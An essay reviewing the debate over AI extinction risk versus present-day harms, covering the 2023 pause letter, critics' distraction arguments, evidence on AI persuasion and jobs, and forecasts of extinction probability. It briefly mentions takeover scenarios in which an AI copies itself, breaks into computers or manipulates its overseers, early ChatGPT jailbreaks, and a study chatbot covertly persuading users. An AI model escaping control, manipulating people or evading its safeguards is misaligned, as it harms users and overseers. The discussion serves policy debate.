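Kapoor and Narayanan also accused the signatories of criti-hype, which is criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' exaggerated claims. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote an essay on this habit that Vice later featured. Suppose a company announces that its model has passed the bar exam. A critic takes this as proof that the model can do a lawyer's job and warns of mass unemployment. The warning gives the company free publicity and leads readers to overestimate how well the product can do legal work.

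The letter claimed that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's own report on GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that tests designed for humans are a poor measure of how useful a model is in the real world. The letter's only other source for the claim was a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so it was hardly independent support.

But the charge of criti-hype applies only if the claim is exaggerated, since repeating an accurate claim is just reporting. A company's wish to have its model seem strong doesn't show that the model is weak. Kapoor and Narayanan had a fair case about exam results in 2023, but they had to make that case before the charge could apply.

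Kapoor and Narayanan's other general objection was that the signatories wanted to contain AI as governments contain nuclear weapons. Language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the cost was falling fast, and the knowledge was already widespread. Developers had compressed a model in the same class as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, to run on an ordinary laptop. Kapoor and Narayanan expected new dangers to come mainly from the thousands of apps companies were building on models, rather than from larger models. They therefore preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

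This objection applies only partly to the letter. The signatories cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents for a pause, and did not mention nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison fits the May statement better, since Hendrycks called for conversations like those that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. The signatories wanted to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which few companies could then afford. They did not propose to recall models that run on laptops. Falling costs are a good argument against a long pause with a fixed threshold, because more developers could cross it every year, but they matter much less over the six months that the letter proposed.

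### Does a global priority have to be urgent?

The day after the extinction statement appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) did not deny that AI might one day wipe out humanity, and allowed that the year's advances had perhaps made this more likely. Their argument was about what should come first:

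1. A global priority should be both very important and urgent.
2. Either the signatories believe that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, or they do not.
3. If they do, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems' elimination instead of trying to make them safe.
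4. Most signatories probably do not believe this. They think runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict.
5. In that case, harms that are already happening, and that we can reduce without waiting for any such advance, should come first.

Lazar and colleagues added that a "rogue human" is a nearer danger than a rogue AI, because a malicious or reckless person using AI could cause any given disaster much sooner than an AI acting alone. They also thought that institutions built to deal with today's harms would leave us better prepared for new ones. Finally, they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted god-like AI, which supporters of a pause might also have asked.

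The challenge to shut down their labs is uncomfortable for the executives who signed, but it shows less about their beliefs than it seems to. The head of a lab may fear AI and still keep the lab open, expecting rivals to carry on if it closed. The March letter's signatories had tried to avoid this problem by asking for a pause that covered all the key actors.

A risk can also be urgent even if it is not close. If a town expects a flood in 25 years and a sea wall takes 20 years to build, it has five years to start. Hendrycks made a similar point when he said that the public wasn't thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Lazar and colleagues could answer that the town knows what a flood is, whereas nobody knows what kind of AI to prepare for. That seems to me a stronger argument than the one about shutting down, but it holds only while the dangerous systems remain hard to foresee.

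### Critics with different reasons

The letter cited some of its fiercest critics. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models, is the first work in the letter's first footnote. Its four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, issued a statement at the end of March. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, and had made them in their own paper. But they said these proposals were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

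*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, was concerned mainly with responsibility rather than timing. Its summary traces the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations", and the statement asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. On this view, talk of powerful digital minds obscures the responsibility of the company that chose to deploy the software. Proof that dangerous AI was only a year away would answer Lazar and colleagues' objection but not this one, because some company would still have chosen to build it.

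In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also objected to the signatories' priorities, saying that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". After Hinton began giving interviews about the dangers of AI, Gebru joined digital-rights campaigners from around the world in an open letter to journalists and policymakers. According to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, they complained that the press was treating Hinton's alarm as news after ignoring theirs for years. Some of the campaigners had gone into exile for speaking out against oppressive regimes. Their complaint about who gets a hearing would be fair even if Hinton were right about extinction.

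Some people who stressed present harms did not want to choose between addressing those and addressing future risks. Gebru signed another statement in 2023 with former White House advisers, including Alondra Nelson. VentureBeat reported that when Nelson shared it, she also quoted a working group that thought both present harms and uncertain future risks deserved urgent attention.

The journal Nature took a harder line in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, had made much the same contrast in May, when they warned against science fiction "dressed up as science".

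The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly objected to Nature's editorial. Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so neither man was neutral in the dispute. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the true figure was about 1 in 100. Many leading AI scientists were now giving their own warning, and Nature's editors had no comparable group of experts on the other side.

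Price and Connelly said they were not taking a side on whether the risk was real. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss the warnings as fearmongering, but it does not establish the May signatories' claim that extinction from AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority.

In the Noema essay *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues disputed that ranking. They relied more than most other critics on the argument that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. AI needs people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations, they argued, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and we would see that coming and have many chances to intervene. They supported some research on extinction but opposed making it a global priority, because governments can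 pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark that the signatories had conceded these limits by using the word "priority".

### Disinformation after 2023

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that language models would not bring a wave of effective propaganda, and they could check this against the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters.

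They estimated that making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, perhaps by hiring an actor or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count of misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", misleading media made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. They argued that people seek out claims that fit what they already believe, so extra propaganda mostly reaches people who agree with it, and convincing opponents to believe something false is extremely hard with or without AI.

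WIRED's list could only include cases that somebody had noticed. A fake video of a president attracts attention, but a chatbot that argues privately with a voter may not, so the study provides little evidence about persuasion through conversation. Researchers also disagree about why deepfakes have done so little. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants tend to use AI openly, or to promote someone, because they want to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It contrasts this with Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on cost and distribution. The explanation matters for forecasts because a foreign intelligence service has less to fear from a court than a local consultant does.

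Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested conversation directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and answered again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, a model raised over three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did, measured against a neutral conversation.

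Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. This counts against the idea that opponents are almost impossible to persuade, although changing someone's mind about a policy differs from making them believe a lie.

The models seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, this fell to about 12 and they no longer outperformed coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, likewise found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories among people who were unsure about them. Instructing the models to give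 only accurate information greatly reduced the effect.

These results come from people who had agreed to take part in a study and give a stranger their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and it shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The effect of the quiet version was tiny even though a company with a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, which should make distribution easy. One likely reason is that most people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot.

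Even the large effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Campaigners have met the same obstacle. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If producing the arguments had been the main expense, AI would have cut the cost much further. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted in the 2026 US midterm elections replied to its chatbot's text messages. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads and lost badly, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows how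 they would have done without the ads.

Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast has held up well so far, largely because, as they argued in 2023, reaching people is harder than writing propaganda. They were less accurate about how persuasive AI could be once it had someone's attention.

### Jobs after 2023

AI has not made all jobs obsolete. US unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). That does little to settle the argument, because the letter's signatories were asking about the future. A better test is whether AI has begun to displace workers at all. Kapoor and Narayanan did not list displacement among AI's present harms. They had expected its real impact to be "subtler", with power shifting from workers to a few companies.

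There are signs that AI is reducing employment among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest US payroll company to track monthly employment. After adjusting for shocks to individual firms, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces labour rather than assisting it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

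Employers seem to be hiring less rather than dismissing more. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among young workers, because people were taking longer to find new jobs, not because they were losing their old ones faster. If 1,000 people in an occupation lose their jobs every month and each needs three months to find another, about 3,000 are unemployed at any time. If the search takes four months instead, the number rises to 4,000 with no increase in dismissals. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

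The evidence is mixed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Both findings could be right, since new graduates enter many occupations and a fall in hiring in some of them might not show up in the average for the whole group. Fairlie and Wu did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and whether a job could be done remotely, which suggests that causes other than AI may be involved. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they excluded jobs that could be done remotely.

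I think AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to enter certain occupations, though nobody has proved the cause. This is far from the end of all jobs. It fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction a little better, since an applicant with fewer offers has less bargaining power, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment came mainly through employment rather than pay. Job losses also show a weakness in sorting harms into speculative and real. Kapoor and Narayanan classed them as speculative in March 2023, but by late 2025 economists were looking for them in payroll records.

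## 2023 to 2025: whether the distraction argument is valid

Critics made the distraction argument many times in 2023 but rarely set out its steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets them out, drawing on the Nature editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and remarks by Timnit Gebru. The team was not neutral, because Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The team also says it reconstructed a general line of thought rather than any one critic's exact view, so a critic could fairly disown parts of it.

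### The argument step by step

The reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while they call for self-regulation. It leads AI companies to turn public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to aim their bills at AI that may exist one day.
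2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from dealing with those harms.

Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The distraction argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from addressing present harms.

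| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it draw effort away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; extra money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate the policy debate | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics and campaigners | Probably not; they already had power and money | It could, but companies in many industries lobby for self-regulation |
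| Companies steer discussion to the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians write bills about future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues' most convincing argument is about causation. ChatGPT made investors more enthusiastic about AI and made more people afraid of it, so investment and fear would have risen together even if neither had influenced the other.

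Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence about companies. They note that in February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and that Google took the feature offline. But most companies would respond to such a public embarrassment, and the response is little evidence of what their executives say to legislators. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, but a company could do that and still talk about distant dangers in public.

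The Californian example supports both sides. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present concerns, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. Newsom was clearly still paying attention to present harms. But legislators had already spent part of their session on the vetoed bill, and critics say that legislators' time, among other things, is scarce.

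Against the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that one problem can gain attention without another losing it. They accept that the four effects could cause some distraction. They conclude that the critics' claims are "largely unsupported", which is weaker than saying the claims are false.

A simpler version of the argument avoids most of these objections. Suppose a newspaper's only technology reporter spends a week writing about extinction instead of investigating a faulty welfare algorithm. The algorithm gets less scrutiny, even if there is no hype, corporate lobbying or proposed legislation.

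### What critics need to show

Even this simpler version depends on three assumptions, and critics often leave them unstated:

1. The attention available for problems with AI is fixed, or nearly so.
2. Talk of extinction, and not something else, took attention away from documented harms.
3. That attention would have done more good if it had stayed where it was.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström explains why the first assumption may fail. He admits to leaning towards the long-term "AI safety" camp rather than the near-term "AI ethics" camp. If the two fields share a fixed pool of attention, any attention one gains is taken from the other. But alarm about extinction could make people take AI's effects on society more seriously, and some of the extra attention might go to documented harms.

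Both sides could then feel vindicated. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a year about the dangers of AI, 20 about extinction and 80 about documented harms. If the total is fixed and the number about extinction rises to 50, the number about documented harms falls to 50. But if the editors become more interested in AI and the total rises to 150, the newspaper can run 100 stories about documented harms. It would then be true both that documented harms had fallen from 80% to 67% of the stories, as critics could complain, and that coverage of them had grown by a quarter, as their opponents could reply.

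Häggström considers the direction of the effect an empirical question, and in 2024 he found only preliminary studies, which tended to support spillover. The second assumption is harder to check because it depends on what people would otherwise have done. Without the extinction story, for example, the reporter might have spent that week writing about phone prices rather than the welfare algorithm.

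Häggström had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that the accusations came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. The safety side may be more tolerant, or it may have had less to complain about because its concerns were suddenly in the news.

### Why the size of the risk matters most

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. A smoke alarm that interrupts a meeting is a distraction only if there is no fire. Similarly, a critic who proves that talk of extinction took attention from documented harms still has to show that the risk deserved less attention than it gained.

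Häggström reaches a similar conclusion. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If Whittaker is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. If the risk is real, campaigns to silence discussion of it are misguided. Häggström's own case for the risk rests on three claims:

- People can build machines far better than humans at the mental skills needed to take over the world.
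- They can do it in the not-too-distant future.
- Unless developers take great care, such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

A critic who rejects any of the three claims has a reason to put documented harms first. Häggström complains that AI ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with the case, then speculates about the psychology and politics behind their view. That speculation doesn't show that the claims are true.

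People can rank extinction as the most serious risk without neglecting other harms. Geoffrey Hinton has said that digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that these problems "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström objects that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres left out that part when they quoted Hinton's sentence.

Critics can also defend the third assumption without claiming that extinction is improbable. Swoboda and colleagues examine two ways to do this. One, which they call the argument from human frailty, is that AI becomes dangerous only in combination with human recklessness, malice or bad judgment. On this view, we have good reasons to tackle those failings anyway, so we need not spend much on AI takeover scenarios. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's warning about a "rogue human" has a similar emphasis.

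Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. If a company gives an AI agent more access to its computers than it should, telling the company to be careful won't help it decide which permissions to withhold, but studying how an agent might escape could. And if every possible accident counts as human frailty, the argument becomes true by definition and gives no guidance.

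The other defence, which Richards and colleagues made in 2023, is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would help much, because a superintelligent system could copy itself, break into other computers or manipulate the people in charge. This reply assumes abilities that critics regard as speculative. Swoboda and colleagues have better grounds for doubting the earlier chances. People would have to recognise the danger before building the system and then agree to stop, and no leading lab joined the pause that the March 2023 letter requested. That was an imperfect test, since governments might act more firmly against a danger they could see. But someone would still have to watch for the danger, so even people who believe in these chances have a reason to give the risk some attention.

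Lazar and colleagues offer a better defence when they point out that we can reduce present harms now. A critic could accept that extinction is a serious possibility and still think an extra hour of a legislator's time would achieve more if spent on welfare algorithms, because we know how to fix those. This defence gets weaker as researchers find measures that would plausibly reduce the larger risk. It also works badly for slow problems, as in the sea wall example.

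### Acting on a low probability

Huw Price thinks that most of the burden of proof lies with the critics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) expands the argument he and Connelly had made against Nature's editorial, that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction needs much stronger evidence than someone who only wants us to consider it.

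Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure is per flight and it isn't clear what would count as a flight in AI development.

An obvious worry is that this rule would let anyone demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance seems worth the money. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply depends on those probabilities being reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that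 they are too unreliable to inform policy.

Even if the probabilities are sound, Price's rule can't determine how much attention a risk should get. An emergency room that keeps a patient with chest pains overnight still has to set broken bones. Price would probably agree, since *Big Bang, Low Bar* recommends caring about both kinds of risk.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that present harms and existential risk cannot be balanced as long as one side uses the methods of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless series of future generations, because the result is so large that no present harm can compete with it. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other". They also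 object that such calculations leave no room for rights, which on many moral views a government may not violate even to produce a larger benefit elsewhere.

This is a serious objection to one way of ranking risks, but many people who fear extinction don't need to rank risks that way. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost enthusiasm for using it in public, because the people in danger include everyone now alive. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. That number is finite, so we can weigh it against other large harms. Müller and Spielkamp could still dispute the 1%, or refuse to weigh people's rights against total expected deaths.

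### Shared causes and shared remedies

The distraction argument also assumes that there are two rival camps, which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call a caricature. They accept that the two sides do differ. People on the safety side generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents beyond anyone's control, while those on the ethics side think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The safety side tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while the ethics side tends to give priority to people who are already badly off. But views on many other questions, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work, do not correspond closely to these differences.

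Bristow and colleagues also find a good deal of agreement. Both sides think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, which they blame on competitive pressure and weak accountability. Both fear that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later.

The two sides sometimes worry about the same fault. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users got it to produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine. Häggström quotes Scott Alexander, who argued at the time that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them should join forces, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". A reliable way to keep a model within its limits would help both groups.

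But better control of language models would not have helped the Dutch parents whom an algorithm wrongly accused of welfare fraud. Alexander was writing about a chatbot that did things its maker had tried to prevent, while many of the harms from predictive AI come from software that does what its buyer wants.

Documented harms could also make a later catastrophe more likely. Müller and Spielkamp describe how human rights violations could weaken democracies, which would then fail to cooperate, leaving the world unable to deal with existential threats. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as AI with the wrong goals. They also make the broader claim that longtermists neglect such complicated routes, but admit that it needs more research. If they are right, work on present harms also helps address existential risk.

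Some remedies would serve both sides. Bristow and colleagues point to open letters in support of including general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, restricting non-consensual deepfakes, and legally protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. With that protection, researchers could check whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants, and whether it will help someone make a weapon, without fear of a lawsuit.

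Organisations outside AI routinely handle frequent small harms and rare disasters together. Airlines, for example, have staff to deal with both lost luggage and plane crashes, and don't treat either problem as a distraction from the other. Price similarly argues that limited money and time are a reason for a joined-up approach, because too much specialisation is inefficient.

Häggström goes further and regards the two camps as natural allies against accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly with little regulation. But in a June 2023 public debate on whether AI poses an existential risk, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Torres groups the safety camp with the accelerationists because both grew out of the same futurist movements. Torres expects people who now want to slow AI down to join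 the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it. Torres doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence, so an alliance around a remedy such as a slowdown might be temporary.

### Where the two still compete

The critics' best answer is that time is still limited even when people cooperate. Public alarm might persuade legislators to spend more time on AI, but the committee responsible for technology still has to choose which bill to take next. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but puts more urgent harms first, especially because researchers face tighter resources. Swoboda and colleagues summarize a blog post in which Thorstad argues that politicians can use talk of existential risk to draw attention away from their failure to deal with present problems.

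The way officials describe a problem also affects whom they consult. A committee holding a hearing on extinction will probably invite people who build or study the most advanced models, while a committee holding one on welfare algorithms has more reason to invite claimants, caseworkers and lawyers. Swoboda and colleagues correctly point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the May 2023 statement alongside executives, but we can't tell from the signatories whom officials consult.

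Müller and Spielkamp cite a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy as an example of access. In 2022 it placed a fellow with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows a route to influence, but not what the fellow advised or whether the senators neglected anything as a result.

They also argue that if people debating superintelligence assume it is coming, they stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them, and ask only how to align superintelligence with human values. This is a fair criticism of executives who present AGI as inevitable. It applies much less to people who want to pause or stop its development, since they are asking whether anyone should build it.

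Some remedies compete only for money. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might reduce discrimination but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to prevent a takeover. A company with a large enough budget could pay for both this and research on control.

Other remedies may do direct harm. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) accepts that efforts to reduce existential risk have important benefits, but lists surveillance, delayed technology and inequality among their harms, as well as distraction. For instance, a government might monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, and for what, to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous model. People who campaign against surveillance could object to this monitoring even if it took no attention from their cause. Lazar and colleagues likewise feared that the rules industry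 leaders had proposed for rogue AI would "further cement their power".

The conflict is sharpest over open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model and change it. A researcher can test it for bias without the developer's permission, and a small company can build on it without depending on a large one. People worried about documented harms and concentrated power see these as strong reasons to keep models open, but people worried about catastrophe think this freedom is dangerous because a user can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

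Bristow and colleagues list the risk from open models among the questions on which people fundamentally disagree. A government could compromise by restricting only models above a certain capability level, but it would have to decide where to set the limit. An official who thinks extinction is a fantasy would have little reason to accept any limit to prevent it, while one who thinks it could happen this decade would want a low limit.

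## 2024: the case against using extinction probabilities in policy

Whether talk of extinction distracts from something more important depends largely on how likely extinction is, and people who fear it often estimate that likelihood as a percentage. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay arguing that these estimates are too unreliable to guide governments. Their book, published that September, includes a chapter arguing that AI is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The two arguments are separate, because someone could find the chapter unconvincing and still agree that nobody knows whether the risk is 10% or one in a million.

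### The book's six principles

Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published a month after the book, summarises the chapter as follows:

1. Generality is a ladder. General-purpose computers replaced machines built for one task, machine learning removed the need to write new software for each task, and pretrained language models removed the need to collect new data. AGI is a "serious long-term possibility", but "we're not very high up on the ladder yet".
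2. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, is not new. Programmers have used software to write better software since they invented compilers, which turn readable code into machine code.
3. New capabilities require real-world experience. Most human knowledge is unwritten, and AI will have to learn much of it through slow contact with people, as self-driving cars had to learn on public streets.
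4. People owe their power to technology more than to their brains, and AI adds to that power. There is no reason to expect an AI acting alone to be more capable than people using AI.
5. Defenders can use powerful AI too. Hackers have long had automated tools for finding software flaws, but so have security companies, and on balance the tools have made software safer.
6. Regulators should focus on specific threats, such as engineered viruses, and not on the models. Researchers can only speculate about how to control a superintelligence that nobody has built.

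Much of the argument for slow progress depends on the third principle. Understanding AI adds that a company training a model to design rockets needs data about rockets, and that data about French literature will not help. The argument is convincing for driving or drug testing, where each lesson takes time on a road or in a clinic. It is much less convincing for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts without waiting for anyone. An AI system could therefore become very good at breaking into other computers while still driving poorly.

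The fourth principle depends on people's own AI continuing to act in their interest. If most companies defend themselves with copies of the same few models, a fault that makes one copy act against its owner may be present in all the others.

### No reference class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that a probability estimate carries no weight without evidence behind it. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They held governments to a higher standard than gamblers or companies, because a state that limits people's freedom must justify doing so and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts open models, for example, has to justify the loss to the people who would have used them.

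Narayanan and Kapoor saw only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. One is induction, which estimates the probability of an event from a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always involves judgment. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

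Extinction caused by AI is even less like anything on record. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Together, these give a probability that a sceptic can check. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI, by assuming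 that AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not show whether people could control AGI.

A reader's comment under the essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. We can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody acts, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their products controllable as a normal part of business. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

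### Subjective estimates that differ a hundredfold

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor took their evidence on this from what they considered the best exercise of its kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Of these, 89 were experts in various fields and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that helped others to be accurate. These were the estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

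| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read from the chart | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. A fairly worried AI expert's estimate was at least 100 times that of a fairly relaxed superforecaster.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that after four months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

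They inferred that hardly any evidence could change a forecaster's mind about this risk. Later work by the same institute gives some reason to doubt this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* studied 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants worked together to find the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people and produced 75 questions whose answers, the participants said, would significantly change their views about AI risk. People can therefore name evidence that should change their minds, though they may not change them when it arrives.

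### Forecasters F and G

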